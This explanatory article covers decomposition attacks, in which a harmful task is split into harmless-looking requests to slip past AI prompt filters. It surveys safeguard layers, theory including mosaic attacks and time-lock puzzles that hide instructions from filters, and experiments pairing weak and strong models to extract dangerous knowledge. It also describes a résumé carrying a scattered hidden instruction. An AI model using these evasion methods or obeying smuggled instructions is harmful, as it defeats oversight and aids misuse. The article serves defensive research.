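# Why prompt filters fail against requests split into harmless parts

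## Filters, and requests split into parts

A prompt filter, also called an input filter, is a classifier that reads the text a user sends to an AI system and either blocks it or lets it through. Companies that offer large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) use these filters to keep people from getting help with weapons, fraud or breaking into computer systems. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into parts, which are requests that each look acceptable, then sends them one at a time and combines the answers. A filter that reads one part may find nothing wrong with it, because the part may be harmless on its own.

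The name dates from 2024. The problem is older: statisticians and database designers were working on a version of it in the 1970s.

### Where the safeguards sit

A provider usually layers several safeguards, which differ mainly in what text they process. The innermost is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. The model can assess a request using everything in its context window (the text it processes when it answers), which normally includes the earlier parts of the same conversation but not other conversations.

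A prompt filter is a separate classifier that checks requests before they reach the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has several. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers. A filter that covers a whole subject will stop some innocent-looking parts of a split request along with openly harmful requests, but it will also stop requests from students and working chemists.

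An output filter checks what the model produces, with or without the request that led to it. Clever wording in the request does not help an attacker much against this filter if the answer is plainly harmful. In account monitoring, the provider reviews how one customer has used the system over a longer period and can restrict or ban that customer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes all of these in one product. OpenAI trained the model to refuse disallowed biological, chemical and cybersecurity requests. A fast classifier scans every conversation for those topics and passes whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model, which places the response in a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. This system checks both prompts and answers, so the distinction between prompt filters and output filters is less clear in practice than in theory. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers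 read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and can pause an answer midway for a check. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review.

OpenAI justifies relying on layers of safeguards in biology and chemistry by supposing that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore worries less about a single answer slipping past a single layer. That is plausible, and refusals along the way do slow people down. But bans and account reviews can slow them further only if the provider can tell that the steps belong together.

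The hard cases for every layer are dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Most of the parts in a decomposition attack are of this kind. Someone who finds a flaw in software can repair it or attack it, and finding it looks much the same either way. OpenAI restricts some dual-use help for ordinary users, including large-scale automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but offers some of it to security researchers and biologists it has vetted. It concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain."

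### How the attack works

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, introduced the term and automated the procedure. The attacker's model writes a batch of smaller questions, and the target model answers them. The attacker's model then keeps whatever is useful in each answer, writes more questions if needed, and assembles a reply to the original, forbidden question. Every question and answer passes through the target's prompt and output filters, but neither filter ever receives the whole task.

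An attacker whose own model refuses nothing may still need someone else's, because the attacker's model lacks the knowledge or skill for hard tasks. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a weak model and distinguishes it from a strong model, which is capable and has safeguards. In the paper's version of the attack, the weak model splits up the task and recombines the answers, and the strong model supplies the expertise.

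*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file store. It treats a harmful instruction as an ordinary capability, such as sending a file to an address, combined with particular values, such as the name of a confidential file or the address of an outsider. Filters readily refuse an instruction that contains both, but a part with only one looks harmless. The benchmark's decomposer therefore rewrites each task so that no part contains both the capability and the values that make it harmful. It split the tasks into six parts on average, with a range from three to nine.

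### A salary by subtraction

The principle is easiest to see in an example with no AI and no malicious user. A university's staff database answers questions about totals but blocks questions about individuals. One department has eight professors, only one of whom is a woman. A user asks for the total salary of the department's professors and gets $960,000, then asks for the total salary of the male professors and gets $833,000. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the woman's salary of $127,000.

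The sums are invented, but the example comes from Denning and Schlorer's 1983 survey, *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*. Neither query is improper, and a dean might want both figures for a budget. A rule against totals over fewer than five people would let both through, since they cover eight and seven people. *The Tracker* (1979) started from an earlier finding that databases with such restrictions were still easy to compromise. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, makes the same argument with a medical database and two counts, one of which leaves out a named patient. Dwork points out that encryption would not help, because the leak comes from the database working correctly.

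Denning and Schlorer divide controls into "memoryless" ones, which judge each query alone, and "audit-based" ones, which keep a record of what the database has already released. Defences for language models divide the same way. An ordinary prompt filter is memoryless, while a stateful defence takes earlier requests into account when judging a new one. Keeping a history does not fully solve the problem, though. Dwork notes that checking each query against the full history is computationally infeasible, and that a refusal can itself reveal information. In the university's case, if the database refused the second query because of the first, the user would learn that the two groups differ by very few people.

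If anything, an AI provider has a harder problem than a database designer. The designer knows what the secret is (any one person's salary) and can test by arithmetic whether two totals expose it. Nobody has a complete list of the harmful things a person might build from ordinary answers, and much depends on what that person already knows. Glukhov and colleagues also draw the parallel with database privacy, and use it to formally bound what permitted answers can leak in combination.

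### Four places to send the parts

In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools." Spreading the steps out in any of these ways makes the defender's job harder.

If the attacker sends all the parts in **one conversation**, a prompt filter that judges only the newest message misses the connection between them. The model can still take the earlier messages into account, and so can a monitor, a separate system that reads an interaction as it unfolds and flags suspected misuse. The defender lacks only a statement of the user's purpose. Estimating that purpose from requests and their context is called intent inference, and it has the most information to work with when all the parts are in one conversation.

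With **separate conversations** the shared context goes. *Magnet* (2026) observes that many commonly used detectors assume a harmful request will be visible somewhere within a single conversation. To measure how much this matters, its experiments keep the divided task the same and change only the delivery: in a single message, over several turns of one conversation, or over several conversations. (They leave out products with a memory of past chats, since memory would carry context from one to the next.)

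The provider can still use the account to link a user's conversations. OpenAI describes one safeguard that combines safety signals from different conversations. But this linking is not always possible. Many people reach a model through another company's app, so their requests arrive under that company's account, though OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user. Some requests arrive with no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI says its misalignment monitor, which watches for misbehaviour by the model rather than by the user, cannot connect those requests into a sequence.

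Using **separate accounts** removes the identity that would link the requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) studies agents that work on one harmful objective under different user accounts, so that each record looks benign on its own. The provider still has all the evidence, but it is mixed with everyone else's traffic and has no shared label by which to collect it. Brown and colleagues, whose own defence assumes a stable account, argue that rotating accounts makes the attack harder because the attacker needs new registrations and payment methods, and the switching may itself look abnormal. How much harder depends on how strictly the provider checks identities.

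When an attacker sends the parts to different models, there may be no single company that holds the evidence. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) sent the hard but benign parts to a well-guarded frontier model and the easy but malicious ones to a weaker model without such safeguards. The frontier model's provider then sees only difficult, benign questions, and if the weak model runs on the attacker's own machine, no company sees the rest. Better record-keeping by the frontier model's provider doesn't solve this, because the incriminating parts never reached it.

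### Two attacks that are easy to confuse with it

In payload splitting, the attacker cuts up a forbidden text and has the model put it back together. A banned word might arrive as two fragments with an instruction to join them. The request looks like nonsense to a prompt filter, but the model's answer is as forbidden as if the request had been left whole, and an output filter can catch it. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, uses the term a little more widely. In one of its examples, a job applicant scatters pieces of a hidden instruction through a résumé, so that an AI screening tool assembles them and recommends the applicant regardless of merit. An output filter might well pass that recommendation, since it contains no forbidden text. The attack still depends on the model reassembling the pieces and doing the wrong thing itself.

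In gradual escalation, a conversation begins harmlessly and each message goes slightly further than the last, until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start. This resembles a decomposition attack carried out in one conversation, since both consist of a series of mild requests. But escalation aims to end with a forbidden answer from the model.

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish decomposition attacks from payload splitting and escalation by what the attacker wants. In payload splitting and escalation, the attacker wants the model to produce something it should not. An attacker using decomposition wants to learn something or become able to do something, and every output along the way can be one the provider would readily defend. A good output filter is therefore a serious obstacle to the first two attacks, but it may detect as little in a decomposition attack as the prompt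 filter did.

### How to score a detector

Tests of these defences often report recall, the share of harmful requests that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. If it flags 15 of the 20 harmful requests and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, its recall is 75% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

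Of the 64 requests the detector flags, only 15 are harmful. If there were 20 harmful requests among a million, the same detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms to find the same 15. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so a false-positive rate that looks small in a laboratory can make a detector unusable in a product.

Most detectors give each request a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false positives. AUC, short for area under the curve, measures a detector without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. For example, if two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in five of them (the exception is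 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Since AUC ignores how rare harmful cases are, a detector with a good AUC can still produce the 50,000 false alarms.

Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, on the parts of decomposition attacks and on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its safety training. The classifier had to distinguish prompts derived from questions that leading models refuse from prompts derived from questions those models answer. Its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts. The test was hard because the researchers had made the refused questions by rewriting questions from the answered set and keeping the topic, so recognising the topic helped the classifier little.

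## What can be proved about judging prompts one at a time

Llama Guard 3's poor score on split requests might show only that it is a poor classifier. Claiming that no prompt filter could do well requires an argument that covers every possible filter. Three lines of theoretical work attempt arguments of this kind. They make different assumptions about the text that reaches the filter, what an attacker learns from a set of answers, and the filter's computing time. Not all of them concern split requests.

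### Permitted pieces and a known structure

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a filter, which they call a censorship mechanism, as a function f that takes one string of text. The provider chooses a set P of permissible strings, and then

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is some other permissible string, such as "I am unable to answer". The definition covers filters on prompts and filters on outputs. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a revised version of the same work, add that the provider may choose a different permissible set for each. P can also follow any rule. A semantic rule concerns meaning (no instructions for committing crimes), while a syntactic rule concerns only the characters (no word from a given list).

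What matters for split requests is that f has a single input. The filter has nothing to go on except x.

The argument starts from the principle of compositionality, which says that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its pieces and how they fit together. A forbidden text can be written as w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ), where the e's are the pieces and S is the structure that joins them. The paper's example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The individual functions in such a program can be benign. A user who knows S requests the pieces separately, every piece passes because it belongs to P, and the user then assembles w. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt attack, an earlier name for the decomposition attack. They point out that Isaac Asimov had already used the idea in fiction as a loophole in his laws of robotics.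 Several robots each do something that looks innocent to them, and together they poison a person.

Any text can be divided into pieces that a filter permits, because a fine enough division leaves only single letters, and a provider cannot forbid those without making its product unusable.

A provider could feed a whole conversation to the filter as x, and the filter might detect w taking shape. But when e₃ arrives in a fresh context window, the string contains neither the other pieces nor S. Better training does not help either if an innocent programmer would send exactly the same words. A function returns the same result for the same input, so the filter must pass e₃ for both the attacker and the programmer or block it for both. (A filter that decides partly at random could block it some of the time, but equally often for each.) The paper states no numbered theorem for this, but the conclusion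 follows almost directly from the definition.

The paper also gives the argument's main limit, which is that the user must already know S and which permissible requests will yield the pieces. A model will supply any letter of the alphabet, but a user who knows what order to put the letters in already has the forbidden text and gains nothing. Someone with no idea of S gets ordinary functions without knowing how to combine them. The attack helps people in between, who understand how the pieces fit together but cannot make all of them. The number of such people will differ between, say, phishing websites and nerve agents, so the paper calls for assessing the practical risk case by case. It also mentions that a user might get S from the model itself, in which case S is just one more permitted answer.

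A provider could escape the argument by letting users pick only from a list of approved requests with fixed answers. The model would then be a lookup table, and the provider could in principle check every combination of answers in advance. Glukhov and colleagues think this could take an unreasonable amount of work. Just 1,000 approved exchanges allow 10¹⁸ different sequences of six, which supports their view.

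The compositional argument also covers only memoryless controls, so it does not show that a defence with the right records of past exchanges must fail. The authors recommend borrowing user monitoring and access controls from computer security. They expect a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together to remain vulnerable, because it still handles one exchange at a time.

### What Rice's theorem adds

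The same paper contains two formal results, both about judging a single text. One relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Only some programs behave like malware, so by this argument no filter can correctly judge every piece of code by what it would do.

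The authors concede that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because it is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, whereas prompts, answers and computers are all finite. For a finite collection of texts, a table of correct verdicts exists in principle, even if no one could compile it. The authors repeat this concession in the 2024 version, though in its highlighted takeaway they still call the problem undecidable without qualification. Even for machines with unlimited memory, the theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. It allows a filter that is right about nearly all of them, or one that blocks whatever it cannot classify. The authors compare the problem to virus detection, which is hard for related reasons but which people still find worth doing.

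The other result does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, such as encryption, and an encrypted version of a forbidden answer counts as forbidden whenever the user can decrypt it. Any innocent-looking output might then be a forbidden one in code. If an output filter has no information about which codes the user can read, its only consistent options are to permit everything or nothing. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that prompt filtering is impossible, since a prompt filter might catch the instructions for the transformation.

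### Measuring what an attacker learns

In the compositional argument, a person either has forbidden knowledge or lacks it. Glukhov and colleagues treat this knowledge as a matter of degree in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, where they also formalize their distinction between attackers who want a forbidden output and attackers who want to learn something.

A security adversary scores 1 if the model's output belongs to a forbidden set and 0 otherwise. Jailbreaks are attacks of this kind. A model is secure if no prompt scores 1. An inferential adversary starts with some belief about the answer to a forbidden question, asks the model up to k other questions, and succeeds to the extent that the replies raise its confidence in the forbidden answer. A secure model could therefore still let an inferential adversary learn the forbidden answer.

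To score the inferential adversary, the authors define impermissible information leakage:

leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

Here p(before) and p(after) are the probabilities the attacker assigns to the correct answer before and after questioning the model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The logarithm alone is called pointwise mutual information, a standard quantity that depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An attacker who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and one who goes from 0.001 to 0.009 have both become nine times more confident, so both score log 9, or about 2.20 nats. But the first is nearly sure of the answer, while the second still considers it very unlikely. Multiplying the logarithm by p(after) gives the first attacker a much higher score.

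| Confidence before | Confidence after | Log of the ratio | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The last row shows an attacker who already knew most of it. This attacker ends up as dangerous as the one in the top row, but the model contributed much less, and the measure is meant to capture only the model's contribution. The measure is also one-sided. If the replies leave the attacker confident in a wrong and harmless answer, ordinary mutual information would count that as information gained, but this measure does not.

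One can doubt how far the measure reaches. It requires a set of forbidden answers and a probability for each, which is easy enough with multiple-choice questions, the kind the authors used in their own experiment. For an open-ended project that takes months, it is hard to see what the set would contain. (Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, also count information per query, but for jailbreaks, leaked system prompts and the recovery of deleted knowledge, not for split requests.)

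### The bound over many questions

A provider that wanted a guarantee would have to limit the expected leakage for the worst combination of attacker and questions. For k questions at once this is hopeless to check directly, because the number of combinations explodes. The authors instead limit each exchange separately. They assume that the attacker can open a new conversation for every question, so the defence cannot adjust to what it has already released. If no single exchange can leak more than ε in expectation, their theorem gives

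total leakage ≤ k × ε + D

The term D measures how much the exchanges depend on one another. For each exchange after the first, it adds the information that exchange shares with all the earlier ones, given what the attacker is trying to find out. With six questions and an allowance of 0.1 nats for each, the total is at most 0.6 nats plus D.

A decomposition attack can do its damage through D. In the university database, neither payroll total reveals much by itself about the one woman's salary, so a limit on each query would let both through. Once her salary is given, however, either total determines the other. The two answers are therefore strongly dependent in the sense that D measures, and together they reveal the salary to the dollar, even if ε is small.

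According to the paper, D disappears if the answers are deterministic or independent, given the target. This could hold if the attacker wants one true value and every answer is a fixed function of it. The two payroll totals do not qualify because they also depend on seven other people's salaries. The parts of a real task may not qualify either, and a provider that cannot link them cannot check.

### Safety by throwing answers away

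To show what a defence with a guarantee could look like, Glukhov and colleagues borrow randomised response, a technique for protecting people's privacy in surveys. The system tosses a weighted coin for each question. With probability t it returns the model's answer, and otherwise it returns an empty reply. The rule for setting the coin is

t = ε / (the worst-case leakage of one undefended answer),

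with a maximum of 1. Suppose the allowance is 0.1 nats per question and the most revealing answer the model could give any attacker would leak 0.5. Then t = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the system returns only 20% of answers.

The coin ignores the content of the question, so an empty reply reveals nothing, unlike the refusals that Dwork warned about. But honest users lose 80% of their answers too. If empty replies are worthless to an honest user, the system's expected usefulness provably falls to t times what it was.

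As the number of questions grows, keeping the same limit on the total sharply reduces how many answers the system can return. Ignoring D, if the provider wants to hold the total at 0.1 nats over 24 questions, the allowance per question is about 0.004, and the system returns fewer than one answer in a hundred. If the provider instead keeps the allowance at 0.1 per question, the total allowed over 24 questions is 2.4 nats. That limit doesn't constrain an attacker who starts with 10% confidence, because such an attacker can never gain more than log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

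No company would sell such a product, and the mechanism may well be a wasteful way to get the guarantee. But a further theorem limits every mechanism that meets the same per-question bound. It assumes that honest users also want to learn something, and shows that one of them can learn at most ε plus two other quantities from an exchange. The first is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if the answer to the attacker's question were known. The second is how much the reply raises the attacker's confidence in a permissible conclusion.

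When a toxicologist and a poisoner want the same fact, knowing the poisoner's answer would settle the toxicologist's question, so the remaining uncertainty is zero. Unless the reply steers the poisoner towards a harmless belief, the toxicologist can learn no more than the poisoner is allowed to. If someone asks about medieval history instead, knowing the poisoner's answer would barely help answer their question, so the cap on what they can learn is loose. The trade-off between safety and usefulness is therefore severe where the subjects overlap, and the theorem gives little reason to expect it elsewhere. Filters that block a whole subject make much the same trade-off more crudely.

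### Instructions that a cheap filter cannot find

The third line of work concerns computing time. A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, because a large one would make every request slower and more expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can sometimes exploit this gap.

Their tool is the time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The puzzle consists of a number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and a starting number r. The solver starts with r and squares t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. For example, if n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, so the solution is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 33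 = 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, keeps the remainder 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes, nobody knows how an outsider could avoid the squarings or spread them over many computers to finish sooner. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, so the theorem assumes that it is.

In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the puzzle's solution as the key, then converts the puzzle and the encrypted instruction into digits that look random. A language model makes a random choice at each word it writes. The attacker uses the digits in place of these random choices while a model writes an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the digits from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt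 from a real innocent one.

The theorem, stated informally, applies to any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for each such source there is a model, and a way of generating harmful prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Such a filter can stop the harmful prompts only by blocking innocent ones as well.

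Several conditions narrow its reach:

- "Much faster" means that the filter takes fewer than about t^ε steps, where t is roughly the model's own running time and ε (unrelated to the leakage allowance) is some fixed number between 0 and 1 that the theorem does not specify. If it were one half, a puzzle of a trillion steps would be safe only from filters that take fewer than about a million. A filter that costs a tenth as much as the model is outside the theorem.
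- The hidden message is tiny. Its length grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter (the number that sets how hard the cryptography is to break), so it works more like an entry number in a list of harmful instructions than like a request written out in full.
- The target model is purpose-built. It contains the routine for recovering and solving puzzles, and it checks each decrypted message against its list of harmful instructions.

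Two companion theorems remove the restriction to filters that use little compute and allow longer messages. But they assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use.

Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behaviour is contrived, and they offer two defences. First, an outside body that imposes a filter without being able to inspect the model needs the filter to work for every model, so a single counterexample breaks the guarantee. Second, flaws that looked artificial have caused real losses before, as when a thief used one in 2016 to take more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain. The first defence is convincing against anyone who promises safety from an external filter alone, but it is little guide to how a filter performs around a model that nobody has built to cooperate with smuggled instructions. Ball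 and colleagues also sometimes claim more than their theorem proves. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that filtering needs computing resources "comparable to those used for the LLM itself", but the proof establishes only that the filter cannot use very much less computation than the LLM.

None of this is a proof about split requests. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the harmful instruction is in the prompt, and a filter with enough time would find it. In a decomposition attack, more time would not help a filter that sees only one part, because the part is an ordinary question and whatever makes it harmful is in other conversations or in the attacker's head. The conference version draws the same contrast with the mosaic attack. The theorem supports the wider claim that prompt filters cannot guarantee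 safety, but the claim about split requests depends on the compositional argument.

### Harm that only the world can compute

Ball and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for output filters, in which the filter may use more computing time than the model. The setting includes a measure of harm that represents the long-run consequences of an output once people act on it. Neither the model nor the filter can use this measure while running, although both may have been trained on examples of harmful and harmless outputs. The measure may also take far longer to compute than anything the model or filter does.

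The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. It states that for any model with sufficiently varied outputs, one can construct an altered measure of harm and an altered model that is about as fast as the original. The altered model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's ordinary outputs. The method is the same as before, except that the puzzle is now in the output and takes far too long for the filter to solve. Only the measure of harm, which in effect represents the world, runs long enough to solve it.

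The authors chose this measure to suit the proof, so it is the assumption that most needs checking. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in a text. Working instructions for a weapon would be such a case, and the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches them. Their example of a hard case is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm drop clients with certain characteristics. A decomposition attack is similar in that the harm appears only after the text has left the system. But that harm depends on the other answers and on what the attacker does with them, not on a long computation, so the proof does not extend to decomposition attacks.

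A last theorem in the same work shows that filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them can also fail. The result assumes that some watermarks (hidden statistical marks in a model's text) survive the kinds of rewriting the filter does.

### Ordinary attackers and imperfect filters

These proofs concern the worst-case attacker, and most attackers are less capable. The compositional argument shows that someone who knows the structure can get the pieces past a memoryless filter. It does not estimate how many people know the structure, how long they need to find a division that works, or how often they get a piece wrong. These quantities can also change. In the 2023 paper the user supplied the structure, but in the automated attack of 2024 a model proposes the questions. This lowers the skill required, though only an experiment can determine by how much.

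A guarantee fails as soon as one harmful prompt gets through, while a filter's practical value depends on how many do. Ball and colleagues tested two small filters from 2024 on 1,097 undivided jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 stopped about two thirds of them and ShieldGemma about a fifth. When Llama Guard also checked the answers of a small model, about 20% of the prompts got past both checks. Simple encodings of the same prompts raised the share that got past Llama Guard's prompt check from 34% to between 66% and 88%. The filter therefore hindered someone reusing a known jailbreak much more than someone prepared to adapt it.

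In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a limit below which filtering could not reduce the rate of harmful outputs. In their simplest set-up, the filter samples several answers from the model and returns the one that looks least risky. Going from one sample to 16 and then 64 reduced the harmful rate from 42% to 28% to 26% for a small Llama model, and from 24% to 12% to 9% for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super. They call this a plateau above zero. The Llama figures fit that description, but Nemotron's rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 samples. The measure of harm is also weak, because it looks for keywords and refusal phrases, much as the filter does when it ranks the answers. With those reservations, the results are what one would expect of a useful but imperfect filter.

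An imperfect filter can work better against a split request than against a single jailbreak, because the attacker has to get many parts through. Suppose a filter flags one part in ten, independently, and a task needs 20 parts. The chance of finishing without a flag is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a provider that reviews flagged accounts would review about 88% of these attackers. But if the parts look just like innocent requests, the filter also flags one innocent request in ten, and an honest user who sends 20 of them is just as likely to be reviewed. The flags help only to the extent that the parts of real attacks differ from real innocent requests, and no theorem establishes how much they differ.

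## Experiments on text models and their prompt filters

Only experiments can show how much the parts of an attack differ from innocent requests, and researchers began running them in 2024. Researchers usually compare what a weak model achieves with and without a strong model's answers. Some experiments put a separate prompt filter in front of the strong model. Others rely only on the strong model's training to refuse harmful requests, so a high success rate shows that the attack gets past the model, but not that it would get past a filter.

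### Two experiments from 2024

The earliest experiments used models that their developers have long since replaced, so the success rates are history. The designs have lasted better.

Jones and colleagues tested whether an attacker could combine two models to get code that neither would produce alone. They had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming problems with three possible security flaws for each, which made 300 tasks. In each task, the attacker wanted working code that contained the chosen flaw. A strong model (one of the three Claude 3 models) wrote the code from instructions that left out the flaw, and a weak model then edited the code to add it. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on 2% of the tasks and Claude 3 Opus alone on none, but the two together succeeded on 43%.

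As a control, the researchers gave both halves of the job to the same model. Llama 2 70B then succeeded on only 3% of the tasks, so the gain came from Claude's better code, not from the split. Some pairs of models did no better than the weak model alone. Mixtral 8x7B, another weak model, succeeded on 25% of the tasks alone and on 24% with code from the smallest Claude 3 model.

A second test used 130 hacking scripts, which are harder for a person to divide in advance. The weak model proposed three related but harmless problems, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. At best, this raised Mixtral's successful scripts from 14 to 28.

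GPT-4 judged the code in both tests because the researchers could not afford to have security experts do it. They included no prompt filter and made only light attempts at jailbreaking, so their results can't show whether dividing a task works better than disguising it. Brown and colleagues later objected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the paper's example tasks, in which case an attacker could have requested them directly. But Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet had refused at least 96% of the hacking tasks, so whether an attacker needs to divide a task can change from one model release to the next.

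Glukhov and colleagues tested two attacks on a strong model, Llama 3.1 70B, protected by filters. They started from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard checked every prompt and answer, and a second small classifier checked the prompts for jailbreaks. In the decomposition attack, a smaller model generated three questions for the strong model, then three more based on its answers. The other attack, PAIR, was an automated jailbreak in which the attacker's model keeps rewording one forbidden question until it gets an answer. The researchers scored both attacks by leakage, which measures how far the answers raise the attacker's confidence in the correct option.

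| Attacker's model | Attack | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

For an attacker who starts at 25% confidence, a leakage score of 0.95 corresponds to ending at about 81%, and 0.43 to about 55%, if the score uses natural logarithms. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but chemistry with Mistral. Glukhov and colleagues suspect that PAIR does worse because its prompt has to slip past the filter and also get a clear answer to a question the filter forbids, two requirements that conflict.

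Llama Guard would have stopped all 99 questions if the attacker had asked them whole, because of how the researchers chose them. An attack took about six exchanges, and in biology the parts Mistral wrote drew a flag in about one exchange out of 18. These counts include flags on answers as well as prompts, so the rate for prompts alone must be lower. The model that wrote the prompts also mattered, since in biology Llama's jailbreaks drew fewer flags than Mistral's divided questions.

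### Questions that only a strong model can answer

Both experiments have a gap that Brown and colleagues set out to close. Misuse uplift is how much more often an attacker succeeds with the strong model than with the weak model alone. As a formula, for a set of tasks T,

uplift(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where each r is the share of the tasks completed. If the weak model already manages most of the tasks, there is little uplift left to find. If the strong model answers them when asked, nobody needs an attack. Many existing tests failed on one count or the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, most models scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak, including fairly weak ones.

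Brown and colleagues therefore built their own questions. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones on the same topics, then discarded nearly all of the results. A question survived only if it met three conditions:

- Three strong models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer.
- A safety-trained Claude Sonnet model refused it.
- Weak models got it wrong in at least four runs out of five.

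Fifty biology questions remained, about 1% of the candidates. Uplift was smaller on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them to begin with.

The answer key comes from agreement among three models instead of from an expert, and all three can make the same mistake. Still, some evidence suggests that the questions measure real knowledge. Across ten models that seldom refuse, scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.11 for the biology questions in WMDP.

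The attacker's weak model was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and every attack could call the strong model 12 times per question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Its last column shows an improved version of the attack, in which Qwen first practised dividing harmless exam questions into parts and then used more parts.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Improved decomposition |
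|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. GPT-5's 1.3% is far below that because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The jump from 1.3% to 45.3% therefore overstates how much the attack helped. Compared with guessing, GPT-5's help added about 20 points, or 26 with the improved attack. In a control, Qwen wrote the parts, answered them itself and combined the answers. It scored between 28% and 33%, depending on the number of parts, so GPT-5's own contribution was a little smaller still. The uplift is still substantial, and much larger than that of the four jailbreaks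 tried against GPT-5, which all scored below 25%.

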